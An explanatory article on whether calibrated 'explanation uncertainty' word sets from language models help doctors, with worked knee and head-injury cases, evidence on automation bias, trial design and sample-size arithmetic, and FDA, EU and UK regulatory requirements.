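Suppose the doctor treating the football player suspects a tear of the medial collateral ligament, on the inner side of the knee. The decisive findings are the blow to the outer side and a looseness on the inner side when the doctor pushes the knee inward. The doctor types in the two-sentence account of the tackle, and the model answers that the student has a torn medial meniscus. The set is the one that Li and Huai print. The comparison looks like this:

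| Who named it | Finding | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Both | "lateral" | Asks the student to point to where the other player hit him |
| Only the model | "twisting" | Asks whether the foot was fixed while the body turned, which makes a meniscus tear more plausible |
| Only the model | "knee", "tackled", "from", "occurred" | Ignores them, because they add nothing |
| Only the doctor | Looseness on the inner side | Notices that the question didn't mention it, adds it and asks again |

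The most useful word is "twisting", because the doctor had focused on the blow and may have paid too little attention to the twist. The looseness is also useful because the model couldn't have taken it into account, so its first answer doesn't count against the doctor's diagnosis.

The doctor could then test whether "lateral" affected the diagnosis by changing it to "medial". Changing the word is better than deleting it, because deletion leaves the direction of the blow unknown, while the change describes a different injury. If the model still diagnoses a torn medial meniscus, the direction probably didn't determine its answer. The answer might still be right, since twisting alone can tear a meniscus, but the doctor shouldn't count "lateral" as an explanation for it.

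None of this shows whether the student has torn the ligament, the meniscus or both. A full examination and perhaps an MRI scan can, and the doctor might well have ordered the scan without consulting a model. The set is only a small help here, as a reminder to ask about the twist.

### A head injury and a missing drug

An omission can matter more. In an invented case, a 76-year-old woman trips over a rug and hits her forehead. She does not lose consciousness, has a mild headache and seems alert. She takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that reduces clotting), for an irregular heartbeat. The model advises sending her home with written instructions. Its explanation set contains "tripped", "forehead", "headache" and "alert", but not "apixaban".

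These words describe a minor injury, so the set seems to fit the advice. But the doctor wrote down "apixaban" before looking at the answer, because anticoagulants increase the risk of bleeding inside the skull. A patient who takes one can look well at first and get worse later, so doctors consider a CT scan even after a fairly minor blow.

The doctor first checks the question. If it didn't mention apixaban, the model's advice was for a different, safer patient, and the doctor can disregard it. If the question did mention the drug, the model may have ignored it, or may have used it but given it a low score. The doctor can compare the advice with and without the drug:

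| Advice with apixaban in the question | Advice without it | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Send her home | Send her home | The drug made no visible difference, although it should have. The doctor has good reason to reject the advice. |
| Scan | Send her home | The drug influenced the advice, and the set was wrong to leave it out. |
| Scan | Scan | Something else, such as her age, may be enough to justify the scan. The drug may or may not have played a part. |

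The first row fits the case as described. But the doctor doesn't need these extra questions to decide about the scan, because the reason for it is the drug, not the model's opinion of it. The doctor should consider the scan straight away, and find out when the patient took her last dose in case she needs treatment to reverse the drug's effect. The extra questions mainly help the doctor decide how far to trust the model with the next patient.

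If the model had recommended a scan but the set had left out "apixaban", the omission would matter less because the doctor would do the scan anyway. The doctor would still have to make sure that the radiologist and the next shift knew about the drug.

The procedure would fail here if the doctor had also forgotten about the apixaban. The drug would appear on neither list, the comparison would show perfect agreement, and only reading the list of the patient's medications would reveal the danger. A small set is therefore never a reason to skip the rest of the note, treat the answer as confirmed, cancel a test or stop considering other diagnoses.

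### Large sets, empty sets and doubtful answers

If the set is large, comparing every word would take too long, so the doctor can search it for the one or two decisive findings and ignore the rest. The guarantee applies to the whole set. If the set has 40 words and the doctor reads only the five highest-scoring ones, those five could miss far more of the reference words than α allows. A large set also isn't a reliable warning about the answer.

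If the set is empty, the doctor should judge the answer as they would if the software had no explanation feature. An empty set may also indicate a technical fault, such as the model failing to return the scores in the expected form. If empty sets keep appearing, the doctor should tell whoever maintains the software.

The hardest case is when the explanation set is plausible but the answer is doubtful. The doctor may dismiss the doubt because the words look right. To test whether the words support the answer, the doctor can write one sentence arguing from them to the model's answer and another arguing from them to the best alternative. In the head injury case, "tripped", "forehead" and "headache" fit a harmless bruise, but they also fit the early stage of a bleed. If both sentences are equally convincing, the words don't support the model's answer over the alternative, and the doctor should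 remain doubtful and look for a finding that separates the two diagnoses.

Acting on a small explanation set takes some discipline. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer only 64.6% of the time after seeing a wrong answer from the model (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). They kept it much less often when the wrong answer came with a supporting citation, and a plausible word set might have a similar effect.

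### A warning signal about the answer

Doctors might benefit more from a signal that rates the answer itself. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. All evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured light.

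Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers scored each physician's whole diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in.

According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software set the light's colour from the average. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy is 85% and the ratings are 90%, 80% and 70%, the average is 80% and the light is red.

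The colours match one radiologist's preference for a few labels, such as "highly confident" and "uncertain", over percentages. "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%," the radiologist told Lu and colleagues, who had asked how software should present its predictions.

The signal in the trial combined three models' ratings of the recommendation. It didn't rate the explanation, so the trial doesn't show that a measure of uncertainty about an explanation would help. The size of a word set is only weak evidence about the answer, but a vendor could easily show a green light next to every small set, and it would look much like the trial's signal.

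The trial also leaves some doubt about the signal. Physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the coloured light together, so either could have produced the improvement. Researchers also inserted the errors into the recommendations deliberately. Other models may easily detect such errors, but they may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. Agreement between models is only a weak sign that they are right, so some wrong answers would get a green light in ordinary use.

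If such a signal proves reliable, it could help a doctor decide when comparing findings is worth the time. A red light would justify the full comparison, while after a green light the doctor might only check that the question included the decisive finding.

### Does it help to judge first?

Under the procedure, doctors record their own view before seeing the model's answer, to avoid anchoring on it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology readers estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. Their final figures gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and time pressure increased its influence. So making an independent estimate first doesn't prevent people from moving towards the machine's.

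*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of animals. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, while eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its results from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Judging first seems to have reduced anchoring, although both the difference and the sample were small.

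But it didn't make the radiologists more accurate overall (90% against 91%). For findings on which the researchers expected little disagreement among experts, accuracy depended on whether the AI was right:

| | AI's results from the start | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. If these differences are real, judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in this experiment was right on 94% of all findings, so doctors had little to gain from resisting it.

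The radiologists who judged first also revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI. A doctor who sticks to a first impression this firmly will reject good advice as well as bad. Step 3 of the procedure might make doctors more willing to reconsider, because it gives them specific findings to check instead of just a conflicting answer, but this is speculation.

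Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if a language model answers before or after the physician, using 70 US physicians, mostly in internal medicine. Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources such as search engines and medical references, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the model, and 85% when the model answered first. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the model went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

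That result counts against judging first, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. Physicians who answered first had to paste their answers into the model along with the case, and the model tended to repeat their diagnoses, so they got a less independent second opinion. The procedure is meant to avoid this by leaving the doctor's diagnosis out of the prompt. No group in the trial worked that way, so it is unclear how much this would help.

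The least favourable evidence comes from a test with a failing AI. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the experiment fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. Half the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their answer.

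In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged before seeing its advice gave the right final answer 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. The first group's unaided judgments had not become significantly worse during the experiment, so many of these participants must have changed a right answer after seeing the advice. Only six of the 48 participants reported, without prompting, that they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable.

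Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated 96% accuracy may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, showing a model's general accuracy, as Qazi and colleagues did, could also backfire when the model performs worse than its benchmark. The researchers also deliberately paired each of the last ten recordings with the wrong image, so judging first may not fully explain the result. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that writing down a verdict protects a doctor from bad advice.

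The case for the first step is therefore weaker than it seems. The main reason to write the list first is that a doctor who has already read the set will probably repeat its words, and the comparison needs an independent list. Participants in these experiments recorded a verdict or an estimate, or, in Everett and colleagues' trial, a fuller analysis that the model then saw. None of them compared a short list of decisive findings with a model's independent list, and that comparison might work better or worse.

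### When the procedure is worth the time

Judging first doesn't have to take much longer. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case and those who saw the model's answer first took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds.

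The whole procedure would take longer, because the doctor must also check the record and perhaps ask the model several more questions. An extra 90 seconds for each of 20 questions in a shift would add up to half an hour. Few doctors have that much time to spare, and a rushed doctor may skip the checks and only look at the set. Software could help, for example by hiding the answer until the doctor has entered a finding, or by running the repeated questions in the background.

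The doctor could also save the full procedure for decisions that are dangerous to get wrong or hard to reverse, such as giving a clot-dissolving drug or sending home a patient with a head injury. The procedure makes sense, too, when the model's answer conflicts with the doctor's own. For a routine question, such as the usual dose of a common antibiotic, checking a reliable reference is quicker and more informative than studying which words the model scored highly.

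Much of the procedure would work without a word set. With any model, a doctor can list the decisive findings, check that the question includes them, and ask again with one changed. The set adds findings that the doctor didn't list and a hint that the model may not have used something in the question. In the head injury case, a doctor who had written down "apixaban" would not have needed that hint to question the advice to send the patient home.

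## What evidence is needed before such sets guide patient care?

A hospital should want evidence that doctors make better decisions when they see explanation uncertainty sets, and so far there is none. It could gather this evidence in six stages, starting with the cheapest, since an early failure saves the cost of the later ones:

| Stage | Claim it could refute |
|---|---|
| Local validation on real notes | The sets are short and contain the promised share of the words that local physicians consider essential |
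| Faithfulness tests | The words in the set influenced the model's answer |
| Reader trial, in which doctors judge written cases | The sets help doctors reject wrong answers without rejecting more right ones |
| Silent running beside normal care | The software works on current patients |
| Randomised trial | Patients do better when their doctors see the sets |
| Monitoring | The earlier results still hold |

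No doctor treats a patient with the help of a set until the randomised trial.

### Local validation on real notes

The hospital could draw 400 recent notes at random from the department that would use the sets, and pair each with a question a doctor might ask. Three physicians would mark the essential words without seeing the model's scores or each other's marks. The hospital would choose the cutoff with 200 notes and test it on the other 200.

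If the physicians disagree about which words matter, good coverage means little. A simple percentage exaggerates their agreement, because most words in a note are unimportant. Two physicians who each mark 10% of the words at random will agree about 82% of them (1% that both mark and 81% that neither marks). Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If the physicians actually agree about 90% of the words:

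kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Clearer instructions may improve agreement. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, an early tool for grading doctors' written reasoning had reliability scores of 0.53 to 0.64, while a revised version reached 0.84 in a different study. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, recommend measuring agreement using the final instructions on material that nobody has scored before.

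The hospital should also report the average loss for each important group of patients, which requires enough notes from each group. If losses have a standard deviation of 0.35, 50 notes from patients over 75 give that group's average only to within about 0.10. Narrowing this margin to 0.05 takes about 200 notes.

An average can also hide dangerous omissions. *A rubric landscape* describes an experiment in which language models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria in difficult clinical scenarios, but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. It recommends safety limits that good results elsewhere can't offset. For word sets, the physicians could label words such as "pregnant" or "apixaban" as critical, and the hospital could count the sets that miss any of them. If 300 notes contain a critical word and no set misses one, the true rate of such omissions is probably below 1%,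 because a rate of 1% would produce this result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Sets that may miss 45% of the reference words on average would probably not pass. The hospital could accept longer sets and calibrate on critical omissions instead, since adding words to a set can never cause such an omission.

### Faithfulness tests on the deployed model

The hospital or vendor would next run removal and hint tests with the same model, prompt and settings that doctors will use. If removing all the words in a set changes the answer no more often than removing the same number of other medical words, there is no good evidence that the set shows what the answer depended on.

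If the sets fail here, doctors might still use them as reminders of findings to check, but the software shouldn't call them the model's reasons. The reader trial should then label them "findings to check", because doctors may respond differently to that label than to "why the model chose this answer".

### Designing the reader trial

Earlier trials rarely separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. A better design would randomly assign doctors to four groups that judge the same cases with the same answers:

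| Group | What doctors see | Why the group is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | The model's answer | Shows how often doctors accept wrong answers without any explanation |
| Rationale | The answer and a written explanation | Shows whether ordinary prose works better or worse than a word set |
| Word set | The answer and the calibrated set | Tests the product |
| Sham set | The answer and equally many words drawn at random from the other medical findings in the case | Shows whether the choice of words matters |

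The sham set serves as a placebo. If real and sham sets both make doctors reject more wrong answers, any short list may prompt them to reread the case, and the hospital could get the benefit without calibration. If both make doctors accept more wrong answers, highlighting any words may make an answer more persuasive. Only a difference between the effects of real and sham sets would show that the model's scores contribute something.

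Each doctor would judge 40 cases, as the general practitioners did in Chu and colleagues' study of explanation formats, and in every group the model's answer would be wrong in ten of them. The researchers should use mistakes the model actually made, because doctors will meet these in practice and an invented error has no natural word set. They should also draw the wrong answers from a large pool, perhaps 60 cases, and balance them across the groups. If every doctor saw the same ten wrong answers, one unusually tempting mistake could decide the result.

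A 25% error rate is probably higher than doctors would see in practice, and it may make them more suspicious as the trial goes on. But at a realistic rate of, say, 5%, each doctor would have to review 200 cases to see ten mistakes.

The main outcome is how often doctors accept a wrong answer, meaning that their final answer matches it. The trial should also measure how often they reject a right answer, how often their final answer is correct, and how long they take. Final accuracy matters because a doctor can reject one wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

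### How many doctors?

Suppose doctors accept 30% of wrong answers when they see the answer alone, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 20% with the word set. They want an 80% chance of finding a real effect of this size (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of wrong-answer assessments needed in each group:

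n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80)]² ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 293

Here 0.25 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power.

The formula assumes that the assessments are independent, but ten assessments by one trusting doctor will resemble each other. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 (none) to 1 (each doctor always does the same). With ten wrong answers per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

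design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The trial then needs 293 × 1.9 ≈ 557 assessments per group, or about 56 doctors. Four groups need 224 doctors and 8,960 assessments, including the cases with right answers. If each case takes three minutes, each doctor's 40 cases will take two hours.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the plan | Doctors per group |
|---|---|
| None | 56 |
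| 20 wrong answers per doctor instead of ten | 43 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | about 82 |
| Three equally important comparisons, with the 5% risk divided among them | 75 |
| A smaller effect, from 30% to 25% | 238 |

Doubling the number of wrong answers helps little, because the same doctors make the extra assessments. To keep the trial at 56 doctors per group, the researchers would have to name one main comparison in advance, presumably between the word set and the answer alone. The trial would also need fewer doctors if each one saw all four formats, but a doctor who has seen a few odd sham sets may stop trusting the real ones.

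Small trials leave open whether doctors rely too much on an assistant. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations, the assistant was wrong in only 98, which was too few to settle this.

A trial of this size could still miss an important harm. Suppose the model is right in 900 of every 1,000 ordinary cases. If doctors accept 20% of its wrong answers instead of 30%, they avoid ten mistakes. But if the sets also make them reject 12% of its right answers instead of 10%, they reject 18 more right answers. The benefit disappears once rejection of right answers rises by 1.1 percentage points (10 ÷ 900), assuming that each rejection turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. With 56 doctors per group and 30 right answers each, the trial could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if it reached at least 16% or 17%, approximately. Because a significant fall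 in accepted mistakes wouldn't be enough, the researchers should use both results, with their margins of error, to estimate the net effect at the model's real error rate.

### Silent running beside normal care

In silent running, the software processes current cases but doctors don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a British hospital trust that first ran an AI system for chest X-rays this way. The trust later compared the outputs with the records and used the findings to choose settings and prepare its safety documents.

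For word sets, silent running could reveal missing scores, empty sets, long delays and poor coverage on current notes. Physicians would have to mark a sample of those notes to measure coverage. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) points out that silent running can't directly show whether a tool saves doctors work or time, because nobody acts on the output.

Silent testing is also harder with a language model than with X-ray software, because an X-ray exists whether or not anyone runs the software, but a question to the model exists only if a doctor types it. The hospital could let doctors use the model as usual and calculate the word set in the background, but doctors would still see the model's answer, so only the set would be hidden from them. If the hospital instead generated questions automatically from the notes, they would not reproduce the omissions and loose wording that doctors introduce.

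*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) places silent evaluation before any study in which clinicians see the output. For word sets the order hardly matters, so a hospital could do both at once. But it would have to write much of its own protocol. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on AI after deployment, cites another review that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare.

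### How far trials in real care reach

Randomised trials have now tested language models with real patients, but they provide little evidence about explanations. Tao and colleagues tested a chatbot for patients about to see a specialist. Their main outcomes were the length of the consultation, patients' ratings of communication, and specialists' ratings of how well a report on each patient helped to coordinate care. They did not measure whether patients recovered better. The specialists gave the chatbot's reports 3.69 out of 5 and the control reports 1.73, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

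A trial in Kenya came much closer to providing the evidence that word sets need. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The assistant read the notes as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Researchers telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days to find out whether treatment had failed. Signs of failure included returning with the same symptoms or going to hospital unexpectedly.

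Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the assistant was associated with an estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

Earlier results from the same network of clinics were more favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that, in a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with an almost identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That study was not a randomised trial, and it counted errors rather than failed treatments. Experts in the randomised trial also rated the notes and treatment plans as better when officers had the assistant. But officers could copy its suggestions into the notes,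 so the higher ratings don't necessarily reflect better care.

The trial also shows why a study of explanations must count how often clinicians reject correct advice. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in 28.4% of cases. An explanation that made these officers trust the advice more might have helped their patients.

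Both trials compared a model's help with no such help. A trial of a word set would need to give every doctor the model's answer and show the set to only half of them, and the difference in patients' health would probably be tiny. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of consultations, the set lowers the share of these mistakes that doctors accept by ten percentage points, and one in ten of the avoided mistakes would have caused a treatment failure. The set would then prevent one failure per 1,000 patients. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.9%, a trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group, even before allowing for similarities between patients of the same doctor. The Kenyan trial planned for 9,000 patients in total because it was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%.

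A trial of word sets in ordinary primary care should therefore use an outcome closer to the decision. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful model from two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then assessed the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which. A trial of word sets could likewise compare the plan a doctor makes after seeing the answer with the plan the doctor makes after seeing the set. This design uses each patient twice, so it needs far fewer people, but it can't show which plan leads to better health because each patient receives only one of them.

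Researchers could also study decisions where harm is more common, such as whether to scan older patients with head injuries. They could then count missed bleeds, although a single hospital may still see too few for a study.

### Reporting the results

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports of 73 randomised trials in medicine. The median trial had 100 participants. Only 14 reports concerned clinical decision support, and the review classified ten of these as using written or standardised cases instead of ordinary patient encounters.

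Three guidelines tell researchers what to report:

- TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate language models, including their prompts and updates. It suits the local validation.
- DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in live care, with attention to safety and to how people use the tool.
- CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials.

Compliance with reporting guidelines is poor. Only 23% of the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed gave full details of the model version, 27% printed the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), and 12% cited CONSORT-AI. None fully reported how the researchers handled poor or missing input. This is partly because CONSORT-AI, which dates from 2020, was designed for input such as scans, whose quality researchers can check in advance, rather than questions that people type.

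A report on word sets should also state α, the cutoff, how many notes the researchers used for calibration, who marked the reference words, and how well they agreed. Without these details, readers can't interpret a coverage of 55%. Following a guideline makes a study easier to judge but doesn't strengthen its evidence.

### Monitoring and model updates

The hospital must recalibrate after every model update, and it can reuse its marked notes to do so. It should also mark new notes regularly, because patients and writing habits change. If it marks 100 new notes each quarter and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.35, chance alone can move the average loss by about 0.07 either way. An average of 0.50 wouldn't prove that a set calibrated to 0.45 had deteriorated, but 0.55 would justify stopping to investigate.

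Recalibrating after a model update restores only the average coverage. The new model's scores may be less faithful, or its mistakes more convincing. The hospital should therefore repeat the faithfulness tests, which can largely be automated, after every update, and run a small reader test if the answers or sets look very different. To do this, it needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available during testing.

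The hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop using the sets, such as a critical omission that contributed to an injury. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for such rules but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### Would a word set satisfy the FDA?

In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software escapes regulation as a medical device. Under the version of 29 January 2026, the software must meet four conditions:

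- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A vendor might hope that a word set would meet the condition about independent review. One of the FDA's examples seems to support this. In it, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition, partly because the doctor can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A word set looks like a list of such variables.

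A set may not be faithful, so the vendor would need good results from the faithfulness tests before it could say that the words are what influenced the answer.

Even a faithful set would provide only part of what the FDA recommends. The software should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated it, identify its sources, and flag missing or unexpected data. The FDA's example of a good explanation shows how the facts about a patient match the criteria in a guideline, whereas a word set gives some of the facts but none of the criteria. Its brevity fits the FDA's advice to avoid overloading doctors and to put the most relevant information first, provided the rest is easy to find.

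The answer itself may be a bigger obstacle, because Li and Huai's system picks one diagnosis and the FDA generally treats software that gives a specific diagnosis as a device. The FDA makes an exception in practice when only one option is clinically appropriate, but that wouldn't cover the injured football player, who could have torn a ligament or a meniscus. A list of possible diagnoses would fit the rules better. If the system also read an MRI scan, it would be a device whatever explanation it gave.

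Advice on urgent decisions doesn't qualify either, because the FDA thinks doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for it. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". Advice on a suspected stroke would clearly count, but it's less certain whether advice on a mild head injury would.

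A word set alone therefore probably wouldn't satisfy the FDA's condition, though it could be part of an explanation that does. The guidance isn't binding, and vendors may choose other ways to enable independent review. Software that meets the condition may reach doctors without any FDA review, while the rest is still legal but must follow the rules for devices. The agency warns about automation bias and says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it doesn't require a trial showing that doctors make better decisions for software to pass.

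### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no matching exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence and monitor the product afterwards.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that AI medical devices stay in this category. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the deadline for medical devices. According to the business federation FEDIL, the new deadline is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The amendment also allows the European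 Commission to limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has separately proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

None of this delays the Medical Device Regulation. A vendor that sold word sets for diagnosis in 2026 would still need evidence for that use, even though the AI Act's requirements for high-risk devices don't yet apply.

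In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, even if the maker calls it decision support. National Health Service organisations must separately assess the risks of the systems they deploy, under the safety standard DCB0160. The trust that ran its X-ray system in silent mode used the results for this assessment. A hospital could do the same with word sets, treating a set's failure to include an important word, such as "pregnant" or "apixaban", as a specific hazard.

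### How much evidence is enough?

Demanding a full trial for every tool would be slow and expensive. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that AI in medicine should improve patients' outcomes but, because randomised trials are expensive, recommends getting as much as possible from existing data and silent trials first. The researchers who ran the Kenyan trial estimated that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. They finished collecting data in summer 2025 and published in June 2026, by which time much better models than GPT-4o were available. They describe their results as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what such systems can do.

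Meanwhile, patients may miss out on a tool that works. The assistant in Kenya cost about four US cents per patient, and researchers found no sign that it was unsafe. If a similar tool really prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, a year's delay in a network with a million visits would mean 5,000 avoidable failures. American policy has moved toward less delay. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the FDA's new guidance as a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without prior review.

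This argument is much stronger for language models than for word sets. A hospital can give doctors the model's answer now and add the sets later, so waiting for evidence about the sets delays only their extra benefit, which nobody has shown to exist. A reader trial would also take months rather than years and would put no patient at risk.

The case for demanding less evidence is better when it comes to trials with patient outcomes. If detecting the likely effect takes 600,000 patients, insisting on such a trial amounts to a ban. It makes more sense to match the evidence to the harm that a mistake could do:

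| Use of the word set | What could go wrong | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding a doctor to check a few facts in the record, with no answer shown | The doctor wastes time or overlooks a fact that the set leaves out | Local validation, with a count of critical omissions |
| Accompanying the answer to a non-urgent question about diagnosis | A wrong answer becomes more convincing | Also faithfulness tests, the reader trial and silent running |
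| Accompanying advice to send a patient home or give a dangerous drug | Death or lasting injury | Also a randomised trial of that decision, with physicians judging errors if injuries are too rare to count |

The FDA applies similar reasoning in its examples. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it does intend to enforce them for software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

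Matching evidence to risk is harder with a general language model than with a test for one disease, because doctors can ask the same model about a sore knee or a clot-dissolving drug. A warning in the instructions won't stop a busy doctor from asking about both. A hospital that has tested word sets only for non-urgent questions could program the software to hide them for urgent ones. It would then have to check how reliably the software identifies urgent questions, particularly those that look routine, such as one about a mild headache after a fall.
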